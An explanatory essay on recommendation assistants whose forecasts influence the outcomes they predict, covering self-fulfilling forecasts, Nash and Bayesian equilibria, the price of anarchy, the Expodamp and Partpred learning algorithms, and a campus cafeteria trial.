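# Recommendation assistants that forecast outcomes for users who play a game: equilibrium, information and control

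## How a forecast changes the game it describes

A predictive assistant is a central system that gives a forecast or advice to many people at once. Such assistants already tell people how full a road, a train or a swimming pool will be. Their users then decide for themselves when to set off or which road to take. Together, these choices produce the aggregate outcome that the assistant was forecasting, such as the share of drivers on a bridge. A forecast that a bridge will be crowded can therefore make it less crowded, because some drivers choose another route.

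Forecasts of nature do not change what they describe. The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit, whereas a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent can ruin the bank. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had drawn a similar line between natural and social events twenty years earlier, and concluded that economic forecasting could not work. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this history in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on predictions that influence what they predict. Announcing that a park will be full changes how full it is, while announcing rain changes only how many people carry umbrellas.

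A forecast is self-fulfilling if it is correct once users have reacted to it, and self-defeating if their reactions make it false. Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", used it only for beliefs that start out false and then come true, and called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy". The mathematical literature also calls a forecast self-fulfilling if it was never false but is correct because the forecaster allowed for people's reactions.

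### Games and equilibria

A game, in the economist's sense, is any situation in which several people choose and the result for each depends on what the others choose. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, described one by its players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns player i a number for every combination of choices, where s₁ is the choice of player 1 and so on:

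uᵢ(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what they expect the others to do. If s₋ᵢ stands for the choices of everyone except player i, then

best response of i = the sᵢ that makes uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) as large as possible

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Everyone is giving a best response to everyone else:

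uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(r, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative r

*Coordinating users of shared facilities via data-driven predictive assistants and game theory* (Geiger, Besserve and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two people who can go to a cafeteria at noon or at one o'clock. Both dislike queuing and prefer to eat early. If they go at the same time, each gets a payoff of 0. If they split, the one who goes at noon gets 2 and the other gets 1. Either split is a Nash equilibrium. The person who eats at one would rather have the other's slot, but if only they switched, both would queue at noon and get 0.

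In another equilibrium, each diner chooses at random, going at noon two times in three. Each then gets two thirds on average, less than even the later diner gets when they go at different times. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players can choose at random in this way. There may be more than one, and an equilibrium may be bad for the players. A public forecast is one way to settle which of several equilibria people end up in, a process known as equilibrium selection.

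Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give an informal test that fits assistants rather well. Strategies are in equilibrium if no player would want to reconsider after all the players announced their strategies at the same time.

Real diners do not know one another's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi extended Nash's idea to games of this kind, in which each player holds some private information tᵢ (their own taste, say) and is uncertain about the rest. A strategy is then a rule that names an action for each thing the player might know. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium every player does best on average by following their own rule, given what they know and given that the others follow theirs. With E for the expected value:

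E( uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ) | tᵢ ) ≥ E( uᵢ(r, s₋ᵢ) | tᵢ ) for every player i, every tᵢ and every alternative r

### Diners who read the forecast

In a version with a large crowd instead of two people, an assistant announces each morning the share of diners it expects at noon, and everyone else comes at one. Diners differ in how much they want to eat early. Each has a taste i between 0 and 1, which is the largest share of diners at noon that they will put up with. Tastes are spread evenly over this range, so a tenth of the diners have tastes below 0.1. If the assistant announces a share a, diner i expects noon to be worth i − a more than one o'clock. For example, a diner with a taste of 0.8 comes at noon if the announced share is below 80% and otherwise waits until one.

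The people who come at noon are then exactly those whose taste exceeds a. Because tastes run evenly from 0 to 1, they make up a share 1 − a of all diners. The rule that gives the outcome following each possible forecast is the reaction function, and here it is

R(a) = 1 − a

If the assistant announces 70%, the outcome is 30%. If it then corrects the forecast to 30%, the outcome is 70%, an equally large error in the other direction. A forecast a comes true only if it equals the outcome it produces, R(a). Here R(a) = 1 − a, so the only forecast that comes true is 50%, which is called a fixed point of the function. In the drawing below, the circles trace the reaction function R, and the dots mark every point where the outcome equals the forecast. The two lines cross once, at the X.

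```
share who come at noon
100% | o                   .
 90% |   o               .
 80% |     o           .
 70% |       o       .
 60% |         o   .
 50% |           X
 40% |         .   o
 30% |       .       o
 20% |     .           o
 10% |   .               o
  0% | .                   o
     +------------------------
       0%       50%       100%
         share announced
```

Any unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge must meet the dotted diagonal somewhere. An argument from the 1950s that a correct public forecast is possible relies mainly on this fact. The line here is unbroken because tastes vary. If every diner had a taste of 0.6, any forecast below 60% would bring everyone at noon and any forecast above it would bring nobody. Geiger and colleagues also rely on variety among users to show that a self-fulfilling forecast exists for a large population.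 Their linear model includes the evenly spread diners as a special case.

At 50% nobody regrets their choice. A diner with a taste of 0.6 gains 0.1 by coming at noon, while a diner with a taste of 0.4 would lose 0.1, and in a large crowd one person's switch does not move the share. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which the diners reached by relying only on the forecast and their own tastes, without knowing anything about one another. Geiger and colleagues proved that this link between accurate forecasts and equilibria holds much more generally, under conditions that matter a lot in practice.

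When the outcome is uncertain, a forecast can be right on average and still miss every day. Suppose a seminar sometimes overruns, which no diner can know in advance, so the noon share is equally likely to end up ten percentage points above or below 1 − a. If the assistant announces an average of 50%, the share will be 40% on some days and 60% on others. The average is all these diners need, because their payoff falls linearly as the crowd grows. Diners who could tolerate a crowd of 40% but not 60% would also need to know the odds of each.

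### Forecasts and recommendations

A forecast such as "half of you will come at noon" states what will happen and is true or false, but it leaves the choice to the user, whereas a recommendation such as "come at one o'clock" names an action and is only good or bad to follow. The corresponding test for a recommendation is the obedience constraint, which requires that a user who receives it does best by following it. Holt and Roth point out that if an adviser tells every player what to do and the advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to disobey while all the others comply.

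Suppose the assistant in the canteen knows nothing about individual tastes, picks half the diners at random and tells them to come at noon. If everyone obeyed, the noon share would be 50%, just as with the accurate forecast. But a diner with a taste of 0.2 would lose 0.3 by coming at noon as told, and a diner with a taste of 0.9 would give up 0.4 by waiting, so both have good reason to ignore the advice. The assistant would need to know which diners have tastes above 0.5 to recommend the equilibrium, but it can forecast the equilibrium with one number because the diners know their own tastes.

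Recommendations have the advantage that they can be private and differ from one user to the next. For example, a single public number tends to send the identical diners with a taste of 0.6 all to the same time. Private messages could instead direct 60% of them to noon and 40% to one o'clock. Both times would then be worth the same to every diner, so nobody would gain by disobeying.

In practice, a prediction often also acts as a recommendation, even when no one phrases it as one. When a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, and as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the prominence itself makes the visitor more likely to watch.

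### Five questions to ask of an assistant

Whether a forecast comes true is only part of what people might want to know about it. Five questions apply to every assistant, from canteens to housing markets:

1. Is the forecast right after people have reacted to it?
2. Could a user gain by ignoring it?
3. Are users better off than they would be without it, or than in another equilibrium that was available?
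4. Does it harm outsiders, meaning people it affects who are not among its users?
5. Whose objective decides which forecast the assistant publishes?

An assistant's influence is benign when all five questions have good answers. A good answer to the last question is an objective that the people affected could accept if they knew it. The standard is demanding because a good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

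In the canteen example, assume that one o'clock is never crowded and is worth 0 to everyone, while noon is worth a diner's taste for eating then minus the share of diners who come. Without an assistant, diners might expect each day's crowd to match the previous day's. After a 70% day, the noon share would then alternate between 30% and 70% indefinitely, and the average gain per diner would be 0.065. An accurate forecast of 50% would raise the average gain to 0.125, nearly double.

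Now suppose the assistant announces 67%, which is false. Only the keenest third of diners come at noon, and the average gain rises to about 0.167, the highest possible for any noon share. The true forecast does worse because each person who comes at noon lengthens the queue for the others and has no reason to take that into account. But diners with tastes between 0.5 and 0.67 are worse off under the false forecast, because they miss a noon lunch that they would have enjoyed under the true one. The arrangement is also unstable. A diner with a taste of 0.5 who ignores the announcement finds the room one-third full and gains about 0.17, and once enough people notice this, the announcement stops working.

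Geiger and colleagues choose accuracy as the assistant's goal, although they concede that equilibria can be significantly inefficient. They argue that accuracy can be measured directly, while users' welfare is hard to infer from behaviour alone, and that users can easily understand what an accurate forecast is. They also suspect that equilibria in shared facilities are often fairly efficient. That seems reasonable for lunch queues, but the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is inefficient. In that game, each of two players does best by defecting whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both cooperated. A forecast that both will defect is correct, and neither player can gain by ignoring it, but it doesn't help either of them.

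Forecasts can also be accurate on average but uninformative about individual cases. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a learning algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts even when publishing them changes the outcomes. Perdomo also proved that these forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when a different forecasting rule would have had a far smaller error. For example, suppose students pass half the time if their teacher gives them even odds, and always pass if the teacher is certain they will. Both forecasts are calibrated, but only the second, which most students would prefer, is informative about whether a particular student will pass.

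When more than one forecast would come true if published, someone has to choose between them, and the record of past forecasts will not show how they chose. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a forecaster fits predictions to the way people already behave, from steering, in which the forecaster moves people towards behaviour that better suits the forecaster's objective. Either can produce small errors. As Perdomo observes, an outsider who sees only forecasts and outcomes might therefore mistake a forecaster's great influence for skill at prediction. In the cafeteria example, "The first will come at noon and the second at one" comes true if the assistant publishes it, and so does the reverse. The choice decides who gets 2 and who gets 1, and it can't be made on accuracy because both forecasts would be accurate.

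Outsiders can lose even when every user gains. Firms that sell similar products may undercut one another until the price falls to cost. Holt and Roth cite this as a case where players force themselves into a situation that is bad for all of them, though the players are the sellers, and their customers benefit from the low price. An assistant that helped the firms settle on higher prices could forecast those prices correctly and give advice that no firm would gain by ignoring, but customers would pay more.

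## A campus cafeteria: when an accurate forecast is an equilibrium

In the canteen with evenly spread tastes, the one forecast that came true also left no diner with a reason to change plans, so the outcome was an equilibrium. Geiger and colleagues modelled an assistant and its users, found conditions under which accurate forecasts and equilibria coincide, and tried out a learning version of the assistant in a real campus cafeteria.

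### The model

The model covers a single day. In the morning there is a public signal V, such as the date, the menu and the record of past queues. The assistant uses a rule π to turn V into a forecast A = π(V). Each user i also has a private signal Wᵢ, such as having skipped breakfast, and picks a slot Bᵢ, which can be a time, a place or both. These choices and a hidden state X, such as a seminar that overruns, together produce the outcome Y, which everyone can observe afterwards.

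```
public signal V ---> forecast A ---> choices B ---> outcome Y

^              ^

|              |
                                 private signals W  hidden state X
```

The forecast is a full probability distribution over outcomes. A user reads it and picks the slot with the highest expected payoff:

Bᵢ = the slot b that makes E( uᵢ(Wᵢ, b, hᵢ(Y)) ) as large as possible, with Y drawn from A

Here hᵢ(Y) is the part of the outcome that matters to user i. In a small group this is what the other people do, and in a large crowd it can be the whole outcome, such as the share of diners at noon. If two slots are equally good, the user takes the lower-numbered one. The assistant cannot observe payoffs, private signals or the hidden state, so it has to learn from public signals and past outcomes.

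Geiger and colleagues measure the assistant's error by a prediction loss:

L(π) = E( d( P(Y | V), π(V) ) )

P(Y | V) is the true distribution of outcomes given the public signal, after users have reacted to the forecast. The function d is any measure of distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical, so a loss of zero means the published odds are the true odds. In this model, a forecasting rule is self-fulfilling if its loss is zero.

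Geiger and colleagues judge how well the users coordinate by comparing them with the players of a benchmark game. This game has the same people, slots, payoffs and signals but no assistant, so the players must make their own forecasts. They know one another's payoff functions and the probability of every combination of V, W and X, and they can reason without limit. Real diners lack this knowledge and ability, but any forecasting rule determines what each user will do for every V and Wᵢ, so we can check whether that behaviour would be a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the benchmark game.

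### Why accuracy leads to equilibrium

Theorem 1 of the paper links the two in both directions:

- If L(π) = 0, the users' behaviour is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the benchmark game.
- If some behaviour is a strict Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the benchmark game, an assistant that forecasts the outcomes of that behaviour has L(π) = 0.

An equilibrium is strict if every player has a single best choice, with no ties.

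Suppose the forecast matches the true odds of what the others will do, given V. User i has picked the best slot against the forecast, and so against those odds. A player in the benchmark game would also use the private signal Wᵢ to predict the others, but the model assumes that Wᵢ adds no information about them once V is known, so the odds stay the same. They also stay the same if user i switches slot, because hᵢ(Y) does not depend on i's own choice. No other slot would therefore give user i a higher payoff on average. The same is true for every other user, so their choices form an equilibrium.

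The converse holds when the equilibrium is strict, meaning that each user's equilibrium choice is their only best response. If the assistant publishes the distribution of outcomes that such an equilibrium produces, users who best-respond to the published odds will all make their equilibrium choices. The outcomes then follow the published distribution.

The assistant saves its users from having to infer the odds themselves. Geiger and colleagues add that this matters only because inference takes effort. If it took none, the assistant could publish the raw data and let people work out the odds.

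The proof fails if a user is big enough to move the outcome. For example, a village might have a single apple grower, with a price of 10 minus the number of crates on sale and a cost of q²/2 to grow q crates. If an assistant forecasts a price of 5, a grower who takes that price as given does best with 5 crates, which makes the price 5, so the forecast is correct. But this is not an equilibrium, because growing only 3⅓ crates would raise the price to 6⅔ and the grower's profit from 12.5 to about 16.7. The cafeteria avoids this problem because one diner among hundreds can't move the queue in this way.

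Private knowledge about the others causes a different failure. In the canteen example, a seminar sometimes overran, so the noon share was 40% on some days and 60% on others, and the forecast of 50% was correct as an average. A diner with a taste of 0.45 who reads this forecast waits until one. But if that diner handles the room bookings and knows that today's seminar will overrun, and so that noon will be only 40% full, they would gain 0.05 by ignoring the forecast and going at noon, even though the forecast is as accurate as the public signal allows. Geiger and colleagues note that users may still reach an equilibrium in such cases, but of a different game, in which nobody makes full use of what they know. Private facts about oneself, such as a skipped breakfast, don't cause this problem as long as they reveal nothing about other people.

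The theorem also assumes that users believe the forecast and act on it. If everyone came at noon out of habit, an assistant could predict a packed noon perfectly while many diners would have gained by waiting. Geiger and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that, once the forecasts have become accurate, a user who stops responding to them departs from an equilibrium and gains nothing. This defence is sound for an assistant that is already accurate, but it doesn't explain why users would trust one that is still learning. Geiger and colleagues call the assumption a first step and concede that it can be too strong to suppose that all users respond at once.

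Experiments suggest that people follow recommendations less reliably than this. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) had people play Chicken, a two-player game in which each player wants the other to give way. Some players received public recommendations and others private ones, and in both cases following them was an equilibrium with the same expected payoff. Even so, how often players followed the recommendations varied significantly, both between the two groups and within them.

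### Two diners, several accurate forecasts

The opening example of the two diners shows what the theorem does not settle. They get 2 and 1 if they eat at different times and nothing if they eat at the same time. The table gives the result of each forecast, assuming both diners trust it and ties go to noon, the lower-numbered slot.

| Forecast (first diner, second diner) | What they do | Payoffs | Correct? |
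|---|---|---|---|
| noon, one o'clock | noon, one o'clock | 2, 1 | yes |
| one o'clock, noon | one o'clock, noon | 1, 2 | yes |
| noon, noon | one o'clock, one o'clock | 0, 0 | no |
| one o'clock, one o'clock | noon, noon | 0, 0 | no |
| each at noon with probability 2/3 | noon, noon | 0, 0 | no |

Both ways of splitting up are strict equilibria, and forecasting either one gives zero loss, so the assistant decides who gets 2. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of influence in 1960. Myerson explains in *Focal coordination and language in human evolution* that anything that draws the players' attention to one equilibrium may lead them to expect it, which makes it rational to play. When a game has only one equilibrium, as in the large canteen, rational players have to conform to it, and an accurate assistant has no other equilibrium to select.

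The public signal V can include the date, so an assistant could alternate which diner it favours by forecasting one split on odd days and the other on even days. Every forecast would still be accurate, and each diner would average 1.5. But the prediction loss is zero whether or not the diners take turns, so optimising only for accuracy would not favour the fairer rule.

The diner with the worse slot might not follow the recommendation. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) studied recommendations in "battle of the sexes" games, where two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. They showed that people who dislike inequality strongly enough can rationally disobey advice that leaves them far behind the other player. In the cafeteria, disobeying leaves both diners with nothing, so the later diner would disobey only if they minded being one point behind more than they valued the point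 they would give up. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, since payoffs can include envy, but it means that a split may not be an equilibrium. An assistant that cannot see payoffs would find this out only when its forecast failed.

The last row of the table shows why the converse of the theorem requires a strict equilibrium. The two diners are in equilibrium when each goes at noon with probability two-thirds, but publishing that probability makes both indifferent between noon and one o'clock. Both break the tie in favour of noon, so they meet in the queue and the forecast is wrong. Publishing a slightly lower probability of noon would also send both to noon, and a slightly higher one would send both to one o'clock.

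A little private variation in taste fixes this forecast. Suppose each diner's payoff from eating at noon varies from day to day by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every value equally likely, and only the diner knows the day's value. If the assistant forecasts that each diner comes at noon with probability 65.6%, noon is worth about 0.03 more than one o'clock on average. A diner then comes at noon unless that day's variation is below about −0.03, so the probability of coming at noon is 65.6%, as forecast. A diner is indifferent only if the variation exactly cancels noon's average advantage. Geiger and colleagues rely on a general result of this kind, which Harsanyi proved in 1973, that a strict equilibrium exists with probability one if small random variations affect the players' payoffs.

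When tastes vary, the assistant can choose among at least three accurate forecasts, each with a prediction loss of zero. Either split gives the two diners a combined payoff of about 3, while the forecast of 65.6% gives them about 1.4.

### Forecasting a crowd

Forecasts that name each person's slot are impractical in a real cafeteria. Privacy rules may prevent the assistant from observing individual choices, and the set of diners changes from day to day. Forecasting only a headcount would avoid both problems, but it doesn't work in a group of two. If both diners read "one person will come at noon" and take it to mean the other, nobody comes at noon. Both come if the forecast is zero, and neither comes if it is two.

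In a large and varied crowd, however, an accurate forecast of the total always exists (Theorem 2 of the paper). Geiger and colleagues replace individual users with a continuum of types, numbered from 0 to 1, and let the hidden state X determine how common each type is on a given day. The outcome Y is the share of users in each slot. A user's payoff depends on their type and on these shares, but not on who the other users are.

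The proof looks for a fixed point, as in the canteen, but among distributions instead of single numbers. Let μ be a forecast, meaning a distribution over possible noon shares, and let J(μ) be the true distribution that results once users have reacted to it. A self-fulfilling forecast is one that satisfies

J(μ) = μ

A theorem by Leray, Schauder and Tychonoff guarantees a solution if J is continuous and maps a compact convex set to itself. Convex means that any blend of two forecasts in the set is also in the set. Compact means, roughly, that any infinite sequence of forecasts in the set has a subsequence that approaches some forecast in the set. The set of probability distributions over shares is both convex and compact, so the proof only needs to show that J is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

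Variety among users solves this problem. Geiger and colleagues assume that, for any given forecast, the advantage of noon over one o'clock is a polynomial in the user's type, and that no level of crowding makes this advantage the same for every type. Such a polynomial is zero at only a finite number of points, so only a finite number of types are indifferent between the two times. If the forecast changes slightly, only types close to those points change their minds. Since no single type makes up a noticeable part of the crowd, the outcome also changes only slightly.

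The proof works for any finite number of slots. Combined with Theorem 1, it also shows that the benchmark game has an equilibrium, which was a new result in game theory for crowds of this kind. The proof does not show how many accurate forecasts there are or how to find one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a reason to expect finding one to be hard in general. It converts a two-player game into a prediction problem whose stable predictions, those that remain best after people have reacted, yield approximate Nash equilibria of the game. A fast general method for finding stable predictions would therefore also find these equilibria quickly.

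In the linear case that Geiger and colleagues work out, the effect of a forecast on turnout depends on how widely tastes are spread. If tastes are spread evenly over a range of width w, each extra percentage point in the announced noon share lowers the actual share by 1/w points. In the canteen, where tastes ran from 0 to 1, the drop was one point. If tastes ran only from 0.55 to 0.65, it would be ten points. The accurate forecast would then be 59.1%, but if the assistant announced 58.1%, 69.1% of diners would come at noon. An accurate forecast still exists in this case, but it is much harder to get right.

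If all diners have the same taste, no accurate forecast exists. Suppose every diner has a taste of 0.6. They all react the same way to any forecast, even at exactly 60%, where they are indifferent but all break the tie the same way. The noon share is therefore always 0% or 100%, so only those two forecasts could be correct. But everyone comes if the forecast is 0%, and no one comes if it is 100%. Giving odds instead of a single number doesn't help, because these diners respond only to the average.

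Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2014), in *r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control*, describe the same problem on two roads into a city centre. If an authority announces travel times of 10 and 20 minutes, drivers who compare the numbers in the same way all choose the first road, and the jam moves back and forth between the two. They propose broadcasting a range for each road, from the lowest to the highest recent travel time. Cautious drivers look at the worst case and bolder ones at the best case, so the same message can lead to different choices. Geiger and colleagues point out that this remedy relies on variety in how people respond to information, whereas their own theorem relies on variety in what people want.

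### The price of anarchy

An assistant can lead people to an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose a slow road always takes 60 minutes, and a fast road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. The fast road is never slower, so everyone takes it and the trip lasts 60 minutes. If half the drivers took the slow road, the other half would need only 30 minutes and the average would fall to 45. An assistant that forecasts that everyone will take the fast road and spend 60 minutes on it is correct, and no driver can save time by ignoring it.

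Economists and computer scientists measure this loss by the price of anarchy, which is the social cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost:

price of anarchy = cost of the worst equilibrium / lowest possible cost

On the two roads, the ratio is 60/45, or 4/3. For large crowds of drivers, this is also the upper limit on any network where delays rise linearly with traffic. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) reports that the researchers who proved the limit saw it as good news, because it bounds the damage self-interest can do. The limit is higher when delays rise more steeply with traffic. The formulas in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) give about 1.63 if delays grow with the square of traffic and 1.90 if they grow with the cube.

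The worst equilibria also tend to be fragile. On the two roads, a driver on the full fast road would lose nothing by taking the slow one, since both take 60 minutes. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) studies games with a finite number of users, each of whom adds to the congestion. It proves that in any such game that reaches the highest price of anarchy for its class, every user is indifferent between their equilibrium choice and the choice they would make in the best overall arrangement.

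This matters for forecasts because the converse of Theorem 1 rules out indifference. If drivers settled ties in favour of the slow road, a forecast that everyone will take the fast road would lead all of them to take the slow one. But this protection would disappear if the slow road took 61 minutes instead of 60. The equilibrium would then be strict, and its forecast would come true however drivers settled ties. The price of anarchy would still be about 1.32.

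An assistant can sometimes get users a better outcome than equilibrium if it gives up on exact forecasts. Mareček, Shorten and Yu (2014), in *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control*, simulated 40 identical users who choose between two options. A central system sent each user the latest costs with separate random errors added, so the numbers were right on average but differed between users. With a suitable amount of noise, the average cost per user came close to its minimum of about 1.21, compared with about 1.28 in equilibrium. The simulated users never question whether the numbers they receive are the true ones, but real users might well do so.

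Accuracy is a useful aim because it is measurable and easy to understand. Geiger and colleagues argue for it on another ground, that any measure of social welfare is hard to choose and to impose on people. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) make this argument precise in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*. Multiplying one person's costs by ten, or adding a constant to them, does not change how that person behaves, but it can greatly change the system's measured efficiency. If all drivers on the two roads first had to cross a bridge that takes an hour, they would still choose the same roads, but the price of anarchy would fall from 1.33 to 120/105, or 1.14.

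Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to measure how inefficient an equilibrium is. Someone has to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's, and whether to add the gains up, multiply them or look only at the smallest. In a case study of Zurich's roads, Shilov and colleagues found that the same tolls could look substantially more or less efficient depending on that decision. An assistant that sees only queues and forecasts has no basis for making it.

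The argument is strongest when there is only one equilibrium. When there are several, the assistant is choosing between levels of welfare, even if nobody has decided how to measure welfare. The price of anarchy is then the wrong measure, because it is based on the worst equilibrium, which an assistant that can pick the equilibrium can avoid. For the two diners with varying tastes, the best equilibrium achieves as much welfare as any arrangement could, while the worst achieves less than half as much. The forecast of 65.6% is the worst of the three because both diners prefer either split to it, so ranking it last doesn't require comparing one diner's payoffs with the other's.

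Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, found that an assistant trained only for accuracy can drift towards the worst equilibrium. In their game, a group can prevent a disaster if enough members choose to pay towards it. Suppose ten people each have an endowment of 1, and paying costs 0.3. If fewer than five pay, everyone faces a 50% risk of losing their endowment. If exactly five pay, nobody regrets their choice, and the average payoff is 0.85. If nobody pays, nobody regrets that either, since a single contribution would achieve nothing, but the average payoff is only 0.5. Either outcome comes true if the assistant forecasts it and people trust the forecast.

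Suppose the assistant starts with a random forecast and then repeatedly announces whatever people did last time. A person pays only if the forecast has exactly four others paying, because only then is their own contribution decisive. If the first forecast is seven payers, nobody pays, and the assistant correctly forecasts no payers from then on. If it is four, the six people who were not expected to pay see that one more payer is needed, and all six pay. The next forecast is then six, which makes everyone's contribution look unnecessary, so nobody pays. Contributions continue only if the first forecast is exactly five payers. Góis and colleagues proved that in a fully connected group, the probability of ending with no contributions approaches one as the group grows.

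They also trained assistants to maximise welfare directly, which produced more cooperation but less accurate forecasts. In some networks that trade-off is unavoidable, because the outcome in which every group succeeds is not an equilibrium. For the ten people, a forecast of five payers avoids the trade-off because it is both accurate and much better for everyone, but training an assistant only to minimise its prediction error does not steer it towards that forecast.

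## A campus cafeteria: learning the forecast from people's reactions

Geiger and colleagues proved that an accurate forecast always exists for a large and varied crowd, but an assistant that doesn't know people's tastes cannot calculate it. It can only publish a forecast, observe the outcome and correct the forecast the next day, a process engineers call a feedback loop. Each day's queue is partly a reaction to that morning's forecast, so methods that work for the weather, which doesn't react to forecasts, can go badly wrong.

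### Copying yesterday and averaging the past

The simplest method is to publish yesterday's outcome as today's forecast. Suppose an assistant first forecasts that both diners from the earlier example will come at noon. Both come at one to avoid each other. The next day's forecast is one o'clock for both, so both come at noon. They keep switching times together and meet in the queue every day. Mareček and colleagues call this "flapping" and describe it on roads, in car parks and at bike-sharing stations. They attribute it to delay as well as feedback, since a driver may reach the busy stretch long after choosing a route.

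Averaging the past does not help these two diners. After many days of switching back and forth together, they have both eaten at noon half the time and both at one o'clock half the time. A standard statistical method would forecast those odds. Geiger and colleagues point out that it would be better to forecast one diner at noon and the other at one o'clock, either way round, because that forecast would come true every day.

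If the assistant keeps publishing the running average, the diners still always come at the same time. As before, each diner picks noon unless the forecast probability that the other will come then is above two-thirds. Starting from the same false forecast, they soon fall into a cycle of two days at noon and one day at one o'clock. The published probability of noon approaches two-thirds, which matches how often each of them comes then, but neither ever gets a payoff above zero.

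Mareček and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation of a small road network with two routes. Traffic swung between the routes whether drivers saw the latest travel times or the average of all past times.

In a large crowd with varied tastes, averaging can work, because each new day changes the average less than the one before and the swings die out. But averaging adapts slowly. After 100 days, a new observation has a weight of only 1%, so the forecast would take months to catch up with a change in the timetable.

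### Correcting part of the error

Geiger and colleagues' main algorithm, Expodamp, corrects the forecast by a fixed fraction α of the latest error:

new forecast = old forecast + α × (outcome − old forecast)

If α is 1, the new forecast is yesterday's outcome, and if α is 0, the forecast never changes. Forecasters have long used this formula, called exponential smoothing, to predict things their forecasts do not influence. In the cafeteria, α also has to dampen people's overreaction.

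How small α needs to be depends on how strongly people react. Suppose the share of diners at noon, Y, depends on the announced share, A, along a straight line with slope β:

Y = βA + c

The slope is negative if people avoid crowds. The forecast that comes true is A* = c/(1 − β). If today's forecast is too high by e, the outcome differs from A* by βe, so the gap between outcome and forecast is βe − e. Expodamp adds α times this gap to the forecast, so tomorrow's forecast differs from A* by

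e + α(βe − e) = (1 − α(1 − β)) e

The error is therefore multiplied by 1 − α(1 − β) each day. It shrinks to zero from any starting point only if this number lies between −1 and 1, which means that

0 < α(1 − β) < 2

If α = 1/(1 − β), the error disappears in one step. If β is greater than 1, as it might be when people are very keen to join a crowd, no positive α works.

In the canteen where tastes ran from 0 to 1, the slope was −1, so α had to be below 1. If tastes ran only from 0.25 to 0.75, the reaction function would be Y = 1.5 − 2A, with a slope of −2. The accurate forecast would still be 50%, but α would have to be below 2/3. The table shows the forecasts that follow a first forecast of 55%.

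| α | Error multiplied by | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 55% | 40% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| 2/3 | −1 | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| 1/2 | −0.5 | 55% | 47.5% | 51.3% | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 55% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/10 | 0.7 | 55% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 51.7% | 51.2% |

With α = 1, the error doubles each day until a forecast of 10% brings everyone in at noon. From then on, the room is full at noon one day and empty the next. With α = 1/3, a single correction removes the error.

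People's tastes also drift over time. Geiger and colleagues modelled this drift as a random walk, and proved that α = 1/(1 − β) gives the smallest expected squared error every day if turnout has no other randomness. If turnout has other randomness, the best α is smaller, because part of each error is due to chance and will not recur.

The assistant has to know β, but records from before it published any forecasts contain no information about how people react to them. Suppose turnout drifts but is otherwise free of noise. Yesterday's turnout is then the best guess for today's, so an α fitted to the old records would be 1. If the assistant then published its forecasts to diners with a slope of −2, the result would be the first row of the table. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that α should be learned from how people respond, although they suggest fitting it to old records as a first approximation.

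### Correcting one person at a time

For small groups, Geiger and colleagues propose a different algorithm, Partpred, which requires the assistant to observe each person's choice. The assistant publishes the same forecast for several days and compares it with what people did. It then randomly picks one person whose choice it mispredicted and corrects the forecast for that person only.

When the forecast puts the two diners at noon, both go at one o'clock. Copying that outcome into the next day's forecast would change both entries and cause flapping. If Partpred changes only the first diner's entry, the new forecast is "the first at one, the second at noon", which comes true. Partpred picks at random whose entry to correct, and that choice also determines who gets the better slot.

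If a correction leads back to a forecast that the assistant has already tried, Partpred jumps to an untried one at random. Once it has tried them all, it settles on the most accurate one. Geiger and colleagues proved that if the game has a strict equilibrium, Partpred will very probably find an accurate forecast, provided it tests each one for long enough. But ten diners with two slots allow 1,024 forecasts, and trying each for ten days would take 28 years. In congestion games where everyone's preferences are known and every equilibrium is strict, a variant that can correct several people at once never needs the random jumps. Geiger and colleagues present Partpred as a proof of concept and did not test it on real users.

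### The cafeteria trial

The test of Expodamp took place in a campus cafeteria with around 400 diners a day. A web app showed the expected queue at 18 times of day, and the assistant updated the forecast each morning. Between 15 and 45 people used the app each day. Expodamp produced the forecasts for 35 days, and a running average of past queues produced them for another 35.

The mean squared error was 69.56 with Expodamp and 74.25 with the running average, a difference of about 6%. The paper's formula sums the squared errors at all 18 times, so a typical error at any one time was about 1.97 people with Expodamp and 2.03 with the running average, a difference too small for diners to notice.

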